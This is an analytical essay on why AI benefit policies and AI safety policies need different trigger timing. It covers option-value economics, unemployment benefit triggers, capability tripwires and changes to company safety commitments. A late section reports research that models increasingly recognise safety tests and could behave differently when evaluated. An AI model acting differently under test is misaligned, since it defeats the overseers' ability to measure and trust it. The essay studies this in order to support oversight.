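# Why distributive and safety policies for AI need different trigger timing

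## Policy triggers and the two kinds of AI policy

A policy trigger is a measured condition that puts a prepared policy into effect as soon as it is met. A state might extend unemployment benefits once its unemployment rate passes 8%. A company might restrict access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model once tests show it could help an amateur build a weapon. Governments have used triggers for decades, mostly in unemployment insurance and public budgets. Plans for AI now include triggers because many people expect the technology to greatly change work and security, but nobody can say with confidence when.

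Some of the plans would share out the income that AI produces, and the others would keep AI systems from causing severe harm. A common view is that sharing can wait until AI's effects show up in economic statistics, while safety measures must work before a dangerous capability exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, comes close to this view. It proposes tying safety policy mainly to what AI systems have demonstrably learned to do, and labor-market policy to job losses and wage changes that officials can observe. The claim that sharing can wait assumes that the public will still be able to collect its share later.

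### Why legislators write triggers

Legal scholar Kamin's *In Good Times and Bad* (2014) divides a trigger into a condition and a consequence. The condition is the fact officials must observe, such as an unemployment rate above a set level. The consequence can take two forms. An "automatic-adjustment" trigger changes the policy without another vote. An "alarm-bell" trigger only pushes the legislature or an agency to take up the problem, sometimes under threat of a penalty most politicians would want to avoid.

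Kamin wants triggers because of "policy drift", the tendency of laws to stay the same while circumstances change. The main example is the American stimulus law of early 2009. The Congressional Budget Office had expected unemployment to average 8.3% that year and 9.0% the next without a stimulus. With the stimulus in force, unemployment still reached 9.5% by June and 10.0% by October. Congress added one small program that year, "cash for clunkers". The presidential adviser Lawrence Summers later said that the administration had expected to get more through Congress if the economy needed it, and that this view "proved incorrect". Congress kept renewing the parts of the law that were about to expire, which suggests that lawmakers acted when a deadline forced them to, though Kamin also cites polls suggesting that voters had turned against stimulus. A tax cut tied to the unemployment rate would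 have grown automatically as unemployment rose.

Settling the response in advance also saves political effort. Representative Don Beyer told the *Wall Street Journal* that Congress held 13 votes on extending unemployment benefits after the 2007–09 recession. In a discussion of anti-poverty law, Hammond (2024) writes that legislation passed in a crisis tends to be badly timed and targeted, and can then go years without an update.

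A trigger also lets a law take effect when an event happens, so legislators don't have to rely on a forecast of when it will. Forecasts about AI change a lot. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between a 2022 survey and a 2023 one. A law written to start in a fixed year could miss the event by a decade.

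The drawback is that legislators must decide years ahead what the right response will be, and sometimes they can't know. Kamin thinks a formula suits recession spending, where the right response is mostly to spend more for a while. It suits Medicare's payments to doctors and hospitals much less well, because nobody yet knows which reforms would cut waste.

A trigger can also go off by mistake. In *Economic Downturns* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, discusses the Sahm Rule, a proposed signal for sending stimulus payments. It fires when the three-month average unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule would have fired near the start of each of the last three recessions. It also fired in July 2024 and stayed on for three months, but there was no recession.

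Sarma and colleagues warn against any automatic "trip wires" for AI. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that researchers had designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People also disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives. This is a fair caution about how hard thresholds are to write, but it is weaker evidence about what a binding trigger would do, because none of those milestones had a prepared policy attached to it.

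### Four dates

Every triggered policy has four dates:

- **Enactment** is the date on which the policy and its trigger become binding.
- **The change in the world** is the event that the trigger exists to detect: layoffs begin, or a laboratory trains a model with a new ability.
- **Firing** is the date on which officials find that the condition holds.
- **Delivery** is the date on which the policy has its effect, meaning that money arrives or a safeguard works.

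The *lag* is the time between the change in the world and the trigger firing. The *lead time* is how long people then need to get the policy working.

The American Extended Benefits program shows all four. Unemployment insurance in the United States pays a laid-off worker for a limited number of weeks, and under a 1970 law a state with high unemployment adds more. The Department of Labor's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program* (2020) covers California and six other states in the first months of the pandemic. The condition was that the share of insured workers drawing benefits, averaged over 13 weeks, had to exceed both 5% and 120% of its average level in the two previous years. Because of the averaging, one bad week could not meet the condition unless it was extremely bad. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods*, the extra benefits start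 in the third calendar week after the week that meets the condition.

| Date | Extended benefits in California | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 1970 | |
| Change in the world | Mid-March 2020: mass layoffs begin | 50 years after enactment |
| Firing | Week ending April 25, 2020: the figures meet the condition | Lag of about six weeks |
| Delivery | Week of May 10, 2020: up to 13 extra weeks become payable | Lead time of about two weeks |

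The table dates the trigger by the week whose figures met its condition. The notice came out on June 2, about three weeks after the benefits had formally begun. The notice can come after the start date because an agency can pay workers for weeks that have already passed. A second notice under the same title, which the Federal Register (2020) printed on September 1, raised the maximum in California and Kentucky from 13 extra weeks of benefits to 20 and backdated the change to June 7. The Department of Labor had relied on unemployment figures released on May 22.

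Much confusion about "late" policy comes from failing to distinguish when a law is enacted from when its trigger fires. Someone who thinks that benefits can wait may mean that Congress can wait to legislate, or that payments under an existing law can wait to start. California's workers waited only weeks because the law was already half a century old. In the same spring, Congress also created new unemployment programs, which states had to launch before they had built proper checks on claimants. GAO estimates that fraud in unemployment insurance during the pandemic cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Not all of that fraud came from haste, but GAO identifies the rush as one reason controls were weak.

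So a policy that triggers late can still need to be enacted early. Sarma and colleagues say that under their own proposal, support for displaced workers can wait until displacement is observed, but the funding, training capacity and benefit systems behind it take years of legislative and administrative work. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude AI models, uses unemployment as the main trigger in its economic framework, and it likewise wants governments to design their responses beforehand.

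Preparation also shortens the lead time. Claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, rose from nearly 3 million in February 2020 to nearly 6 million a year later. A British official told GAO that the department could process the surge without major changes because the online system was already running. Anthropic notes that many American states, by contrast, needed months to put emergency extensions through their aging computer systems.

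### Distributive policy and safety policy

A *distributive policy* determines who receives the income or wealth that AI produces. Examples include longer unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays every citizen a dividend.

The two examples differ in what people end up holding. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* treats the main question in the debate as how far a scheme gives citizens control of capital as well as the income from it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is at one end of this range. Recipients have hardly any say over the assets that fund it, so a person who receives only payments depends on whoever makes them.

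A *safety policy* is meant to prevent severe harm by AI systems or by people using them. One example is guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that terrorists can't steal them. Another is delaying a model's release until outside testers have tried and failed to trick it into giving advice on biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky describes both measures in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

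Governments and companies increasingly plan distributive and safety policies together. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) presents an economic framework alongside a safety framework that includes government power to block dangerous deployments.

### Economic triggers and capability triggers

An *economic trigger* is based on statistics such as unemployment, wages or the labor share, which is the fraction of national income paid to workers. A *capability trigger* is based on an AI system's demonstrated or forecast abilities.

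Economic triggers are easier to measure than capability triggers. Statistical agencies publish unemployment figures every month by a settled method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined Anthropic's capability thresholds, one of which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Only the threshold for AI-run research included a fairly precise number, and the company had not explained how it would measure that number.

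Regulators have often used the amount of computation needed to train a model as a proxy for danger. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, but it is only loosely related to danger. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to keep a way to change both what is measured and where the threshold is set.

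Capability triggers do have one advantage in timing. Karnofsky's primer on "if-then commitments" describes commitments to have a given safeguard in place if a model has a given capability. It recommends a buffer, so that the safeguard is due when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Economic statistics mostly record what has already happened. Legislators can set a low threshold for them so that the policy takes effect sooner, but this risks more false alarms like the one in 2024.

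Either kind of policy can use either kind of trigger, although economic triggers pair naturally with distributive policy and capability triggers with safety policy. Nayebi's *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) works out how capable AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income. The paper does not propose a law or argue for or against a basic income, but a legislature could use such a threshold to start payments without waiting for unemployment to rise.

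The opposite pairing, a safety policy with an economic trigger, is rarer. Anthropic comes close by supporting rules to slow AI's displacement of workers once unemployment reaches around 10%, but those rules are meant to protect livelihoods, so they are closer to distributive policy. A clearer example would be a law requiring stricter safety testing of AI systems once labor's share of income fell below a set level, on the grounds that the economy by then depended on them.

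If economic triggers fire too late for some benefit, the remedy may be to change the trigger and keep the benefit as it is.

### The claim in four premises

*Bargaining power* is the public's ability to obtain a share by replacing owners or rulers, or by withholding something they need. Strikes and elections are the familiar means. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank, proposes strengthening workers' power through better social insurance, fewer barriers to unions and low unemployment.

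The case for different timing, together with its condition, then comes to four premises:

1. Late benefits can be made good. A worker who should have had money in May can receive it in September, with back pay for the months between.
2. Late safety measures often cannot be made good. A safeguard that starts working after a catastrophe does nothing for the people whom the catastrophe has killed.
3. Premise 1 holds only while the public can still obtain payment when the trigger fires.
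4. The public's ability to obtain payment may shrink before economic triggers fire.

The first two premises support late triggers for benefits and early ones for safeguards. The third limits that conclusion, and the fourth, if true, could overturn it for any benefit that depends on someone being willing to pay later.

Each premise needs its own test, because any one could be false even if the others are true. Premise 1 fails for any loss that back pay does not repair, such as an eviction. Premise 2 depends on how soon harm follows a new capability and whether anyone can undo that harm. One could argue against premise 3 that a legal right to payment holds even when the people who are owed have nothing left to withhold. Premise 4 is a claim about the order of events, and it may be the hardest to check because the unemployment and wage figures that might reveal a loss of leverage may arrive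 too late.

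## What delay costs: losses that can be repaid and losses that cannot

Judges often have to decide whether to halt a project, such as logging in a public forest, before they have heard the full case against it. In American law, the work can usually continue in the meantime if its opponents could later win damages that cover the harm. A judge grants an early halt, called a preliminary injunction, only when waiting would probably cause "irreparable harm". Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the harm must also be serious, since some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, don't call for special protection.

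The case for different timing similarly depends on whether the losses from delay can be made up later. Back pay can make up for a late benefit (premise 1), but often nothing can make up for a late safeguard (premise 2).

### What makes a loss irreversible

The irreversible part of a loss is the gap between a person's situation after the best possible later remedy and the situation they would have been in without the loss. A useful definition has to consider remedies because in one sense every loss is irreversible, since time runs only one way. In Sunstein's example, someone who plays tennis instead of working this afternoon never gets the afternoon back.

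Back pay with interest can fully compensate a worker with savings who goes three months without a benefit. A late payment only partly compensates a family that falls behind on rent and loses its home. It can cover the move and a new deposit, but the children have still changed schools mid-year. No payment can compensate someone who has died.

A loss is irreparable when compensation afterward is no substitute for prevention. Such a loss is still finite, so its size and probability matter. People accept small risks of death for money or convenience every day, and Sunstein notes that we take some precautions to protect our children but not others.

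### Why waiting can be worth something

Economists worked out the theory of irreversible choices by thinking about forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a wild area before anyone knows how valuable it will be. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year.

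For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing a forest now yields 40 this year and 60 next year, or 100 in all. The standing forest yields 10 this year. By next year scientists will have found out whether it is worth 150, perhaps because it contains a useful drug, or only 10, with equal probability. If the owner had to decide for good today, clearing the forest would be better, because preserving it would be worth 10 plus an average of 80, or 90. But an owner who waits can still clear the forest next year, for 60, if it proves to be worth only 10. Waiting is therefore worth 10 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 60 = 115, more than the 100 from clearing now.

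The difference between 115 and 90 is the *quasi-option value*, the value of what the owner learns by keeping the choice open. Under the exact rule in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), someone should take an irreversible step now only if its ordinary net benefit exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to take the step later even without learning anything. In the forest example, the net benefit of clearing is 10, the quasi-option value is 25 and the last term is zero, so the owner should wait. Analysts make a mistake when they replace an uncertain future with its average and decide at once. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, acknowledges having made this mistake.

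Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974. As Rauchs and Willinger (1996) put it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, a rational person who expects better information before a later choice will choose a less irreversible option today. Participants in their experiment mostly behaved as Henry predicted. The result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices, such as clearing a forest, and can fail when someone chooses how much to invest.

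Waiting has this value only if the decision maker can learn something by waiting and can still act later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if more information won't come. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies adopting AI, warns that a sequence of decisions is an option only where there is a credible right to take the later step. Under premise 3, a public waiting to share in AI's gains may not have that right.

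The theory doesn't always favor waiting, because the effects of waiting can be irreversible too. A government that delays cutting greenhouse gas emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the gases build up in the meantime. Judge Richard Posner, whose argument Sunstein discusses, treats modest cuts now as buying an option to stop warming more cheaply later. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and the climate may tip quickly.

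The same theory can support opposite timing for the two kinds of AI policy because they differ in which step is hard to reverse. A state can rarely get benefits back once it has paid them, whereas a household can often recover from a late payment, so the state gains by waiting to see who needs help. Nobody can take back the release of a dangerous AI model, so delaying the safeguard may remove the chance to prevent that release, while delaying the release keeps the choice open.

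### A model of risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model economy, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster damages every sector using the technology, in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some of those sectors then can't switch back. People learn about the risk by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

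A planner who counts all the costs would switch a sector to the new technology when:

*yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck*

The lasting loss includes the output that the old technology would have produced and the continuing damage from the new one. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, however bad the possible disaster. The argument for going slowly therefore depends entirely on some sectors being unable to switch back.

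In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the affected sectors stuck with the new technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner would put the chance that one is still coming at about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the very large benefits still to come.

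The 60-year figure deserves less weight than the general result. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, and in this model adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the paradox reverses and faster growth calls for faster adoption, although the planner still adopts gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

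Companies left alone would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The paper proposes taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. It counts mass unemployment among the possible damages, along with disinformation and cyberattacks, so its case for early caution extends beyond what most people would call safety.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, disputes the assumption that people learn by waiting. If they discover AI's harms mainly by using it, faster adoption brings both the benefits and the knowledge sooner. The argument is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of the argument, gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education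 and the possible replacement of workers by AI. The argument suits these harms because a society can live through the first cases and respond, but it is much weaker for a harm so large that the first case would be catastrophic.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and that nobody can scale it back down. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which regulators adjust as evidence comes in. Regulators would still want to enforce the cap when the time came, so they don't need to commit to it in advance.

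### What a late payment is worth

Premise 1 depends heavily on the chance of repayment. For example, a household might lose 3,000 a month for 18 months, or 54,000 in all, before a benefit starts. Even if the law then provides for full back pay, the household may not get it.

| Chance of full repayment | Expected unpaid loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 5,400 |
| 30% | 37,800 |

Waiting looks tolerable if the household has a 90% chance of being repaid, but at 30% it should expect to lose more than two-thirds of the money, even though money could fully repay the loss. A later section covers what determines that chance.

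The average also doesn't show who loses. If lost paperwork keeps a tenth of households from receiving back pay, the state can set up an appeals process for them. If the 30% is the chance that a future legislature will honor the debt at all, there is a 70% chance that no household gets anything.

Full repayment also has to cover the losses people incurred while they waited. If the household borrowed 3,000 at the end of each month at 2% monthly interest, it would owe about 64,000 after 18 months, so a check for 54,000 would leave it about 10,000 short. If it couldn't borrow and lost its home, no check would fully undo the harm.

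In general, the expected loss from delay is the repairable loss multiplied by the chance that nobody repays it, plus all of the irreparable loss. When a catastrophe kills many people, nearly all of the loss is irreparable, so raising the chance of later payment from 30% to 90% would barely reduce it. The same increase would greatly reduce the household's expected loss.

### The cost of acting too early

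Early action has drawbacks too; without them, every policy should start at once. The essay *Radical Optionality* argues that a government that acts on AI too soon may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, while one that acts too late may find that it can no longer govern the technology.

A benefit program tied to the Sahm Rule would have paid people who didn't need the money when the rule gave a false alarm in 2024. The recipients would still have had the money, so the losses would have been the cost of running the program, whatever else the state could have bought, and changes in behavior. Some people may look for work less urgently while they receive benefits, and a tax on AI profits introduced before the profits arrive may discourage investment.

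Another argument for waiting is that if AI makes a country much richer, the same benefit will take a smaller share of its income later. Sunstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who objected on similar grounds to making people today pay for the problems of future generations, who will almost certainly be richer. But higher national income helps the household only if the state can still tax it and chooses to do so.

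Suppose a false alarm about the example household wastes 10,000. The state should then weigh that waste, multiplied by the chance that the household keeps its income, against the expected unpaid loss, multiplied by the chance that the household loses it. If the chance of later repayment is 90%, starting early is worthwhile only if the household is at least 65% likely to lose its income. If that chance is 30%, the threshold falls to 21%. A safeguard that would prevent an irreparable loss a thousand times as large as the loss from a false alarm is worth having if the irreparable loss has a probability of about 0.1%.

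False alarms about safety do a different kind of harm, because people go without useful AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates this loss by modeling a company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable and research to make it safer. In one scenario the company puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. The chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and 100% over the first two. If safety research proves more productive, about seven and a half months of it would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

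These numbers rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan also doesn't measure the lost services and the risk on a single scale, and comparing them is hard because some of the delayed uses could save lives. If a delay holds up an AI system that would have found a drug, the deaths of patients the drug would have saved are irreparable too. Sunstein makes the same point about the environment, where limiting fossil fuels may mean relying more on nuclear power, which also has irreversible risks. Since both acting and waiting can cause irreparable harm, regulators have to compare how large and how likely the harms are on each side.

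### Hard cases

Job loss is the most serious difficulty for premise 1, because its effects can last for decades. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over 20 years, with later earnings discounted at 5% a year, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These figures are for men under 50 who had been in their jobs for at least three years, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*.

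A worker who earned 3,000 a month and loses 2.8 years of pay loses about 100,000. Back pay for 18 months without work would cover little more than half of that. The rest is also money, so a state could in principle repay it, but a program that replaces wages during unemployment would stop paying when the worker took a new, worse-paid job. A trigger set at a high unemployment rate would also start the program when layoffs are likely to cause the largest losses.

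Money can't repair the damage to health. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records through 2006. Among men with long service, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after a job loss and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. An earlier version of the study, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, estimated that a worker who lost a job at 40 would lose about a year and a half of life if the effect lasted. Research surveyed by the economist Ann Huff Stevens also links job loss to divorce and to worse health, schooling and job prospects for the workers' children.

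These studies measure the harm from losing a job, and a late benefit may cause only part of it. They also describe workers of an earlier period, mostly men with long service, who may differ from the people AI displaces. Still, Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates rose more for workers whose earnings fell more. This was also true when they predicted the fall in earnings from the worker's former industry or firm. That suggests that money matters, though it doesn't prove that earlier payments would save lives. The timing of the deaths also counts against premise 1, because the largest rise comes in the first year and back pay after 18 months would arrive too late to prevent it.

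Delay can also let wealth concentrate in ways that make losses harder to repay. The state can tax a fortune that grows while a legislature waits, but its owners may use some of it to influence elections, buy media companies or move assets abroad, making a later tax less likely. If the chance of repayment falls from 90% to 30% during the wait, the illustrative household's expected loss rises by 32,400 even if it loses no more wages. In this case the public loses the means of obtaining repayment, which back pay does not restore.

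Premise 2 has exceptions of its own, because engineers can fix many AI failures after the fact. If a company's chatbot overcharges customers, the company can correct the error overnight and refund the money. A late safety rule then does about as little harm as a late benefit paid in full. Fixing a model is harder once copies are on other people's computers, where the developer can't update or withdraw them. Even an available fix can go unused. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning. In an environmental case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made the related point that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it.

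Both kinds of policy can therefore prevent losses of every kind:

| What a later remedy can do | If a distributive policy is late | If a safety policy is late |
|---|---|---|
| Repay the whole loss | A household with savings waits for its benefit | A chatbot overcharges customers, who then get refunds |
| Repay part of it | A family loses its home | An AI system leaks medical records |
| Repair nothing | A worker dies early after a layoff | An AI-designed weapon kills thousands |

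How early a policy must act depends on whether anyone can repair the loss it is meant to prevent. Missed income is mostly repairable and the worst AI disasters are not, so this distinction roughly matches the one between distributive and safety policy. But help that keeps people housed and healthy in the first months after a layoff has to arrive early, much like a safeguard against weapons, while a rule about chatbot billing can wait until customers complain.

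## Why safety measures must work before the capability arrives

A company can deploy a new AI model on the day it finishes training, but the safeguards for a dangerous model may take months or years to build. If the company starts building them only when the model is already dangerous, it has to go without them in the meantime. Since nobody can undo the worst harms, a safety trigger has to fire well before the dangerous capability arrives.

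### If-then commitments

Most plans for acting in advance come from the idea of if-then commitments, which Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023 and explained the next year in the primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A company that makes such a commitment also promises to hold a model back if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky's main example concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons:

1. The company names a *tripwire capability*. In the example, the model could advise someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, so well that the person had perhaps a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
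2. The company names the safeguards. People determined to get this advice from the model must reliably fail, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal its weights.
3. The company tests whether its models are near the tripwire.
4. If a model is near the tripwire and the safeguards aren't ready, the company pauses. It does not release a model that has the capability, or even store one, and it probably has to stop further development at the first warning signs.

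It is difficult to test whether a model has reached the tripwire. The most direct way would be to give amateurs the model and see whether they could make a weapon, which nobody can responsibly do. Researchers can substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty, but such studies are slow and expensive, so most tests are just questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, because answering questions is far easier than guiding an amateur through months of laboratory work.

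In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no better test would remain to show that, so the company should assume the danger is real.

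Karnofsky reserves tripwires for threats that require hard-to-build safeguards and that either could plausibly do more than $100 billion of damage or are fairly likely to do more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud may not qualify, because banks would improve their defenses after the first cases. The six candidate tripwires include expert help for amateur weapon makers, much faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI research. Automated research matters especially for timing because it could bring all the other capabilities sooner.

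### The promise to pause

By the end of 2025 many AI companies had adopted some version of this scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve companies' policies. Nine of the policies gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

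The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect that month commits the company to delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then do at least as well. Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring.

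Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little about AI safety, and no single company could put in place some of the safeguards for more capable models. A RAND report had described the level of security that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

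The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic think it broke its word, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, because a pause at one company doesn't stop others from developing the capability. But Anthropic could have made a narrower exception. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment had suggested an "escape clause" that would release a company from its commitments if a rival that wasn't keeping them came close to building a more capable model. Anthropic instead gave up the general promise, while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

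To meet the requirements of its earlier policy, Anthropic did develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the whole set of stronger safeguards in May 2025. It applied the safeguards even when it wasn't sure that a model had crossed a threshold.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a new kind of if-then commitment based on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, taken before the company trains it further to solve problems and assist users. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared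 measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as the limit.

### How early the trigger must be

If development is going to continue while a safeguard is being built, the trigger must fire early enough for the safeguard to be finished before models reach the dangerous level. Timing would be much easier if every developer would reliably pause, because they could wait until their models were close to that level and then take as long as the safeguard required.

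Suppose that a measured capability doubles every *D* months, and that testing a model and building the safeguard take *L* months in all. The capability then doubles *L*/*D* times while the work is going on. For the safeguard to be ready just as the capability becomes dangerous, the work has to start at:

*trigger level = dangerous level × 2<sup>−L/D</sup>*

METR's best-known measure of capability is the length of the tasks that AI agents can reliably complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months over the whole period METR studied, and every three to four months more recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same data, puts the recent figure at about three and a half months. The table shows where to set the trigger, as a share of the dangerous level.

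| Time needed for testing and safeguards | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% |
| 9 months | 41% | 21% |
| 20 months | 14% | 3% |

For example, if AI became dangerous once it could do tasks that take an expert 100 hours, a company that needed nine months to build safeguards would have to start when its models could do 41-hour tasks. At the faster pace, it would have to start at 21 hours. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards twenty months after its first policy, although it presumably spent only part of that time building them.

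*L* is unknown for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, such as security against the best state hackers. Even a very early trigger may then leave too little time, and the only sure protection is to stop short of the dangerous level of capability. The promise to pause was meant to cover this case.

### What can make the trigger late

The nine months must include the wait for the next test. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full rounds of testing from three months of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. If a company's nine-month estimate leaves out a six-month wait, it needs 15 months in total, and its trigger should be at 23% of the dangerous level, or at 7% if capability doubles every four months.

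Tests can also understate what a model can do. A model that fails a task may succeed if someone words the request differently, trains it a little more or gives it better tools. If a test captures only half of a model's true ability, the model is one doubling ahead of its score, and the company has *D* fewer months than it thinks. The usual remedy is to have skilled testers try to get the model's best performance.

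Testing AI models is becoming more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Another study that month, summarized in METR's *Notes*, compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognizes a test could behave differently in it, though the ability to do so doesn't prove that these models hid anything.

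Capability can also jump from one model to the next. With a trigger at 41%, a new model only has to be about two and a half times as capable as the last one to go from just below the trigger to above the dangerous level, with no model in between to set the trigger off. Companies can reduce this problem by testing models during training and by forecasting their abilities before training starts. Pretraining loss helps with forecasts, as Kaplan notes, but it misses anything a model learns in training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of this later training, so a trigger based only on loss would have missed the improvement.

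The formula also assumes that *D* stays the same. Suppose a company sets its trigger at 41% because capability has been doubling every seven months, but the doubling time then falls to four months. The dangerous capability arrives about five months after the trigger fires, so the safeguard is almost four months late.

There are some signs of such an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

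Capability has not necessarily sped up by the same factor. Two broader capability indexes show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. Earlier, when "reasoning" models arrived, one of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also showed no acceleration, possibly because it gave models few attempts and no outside tools.

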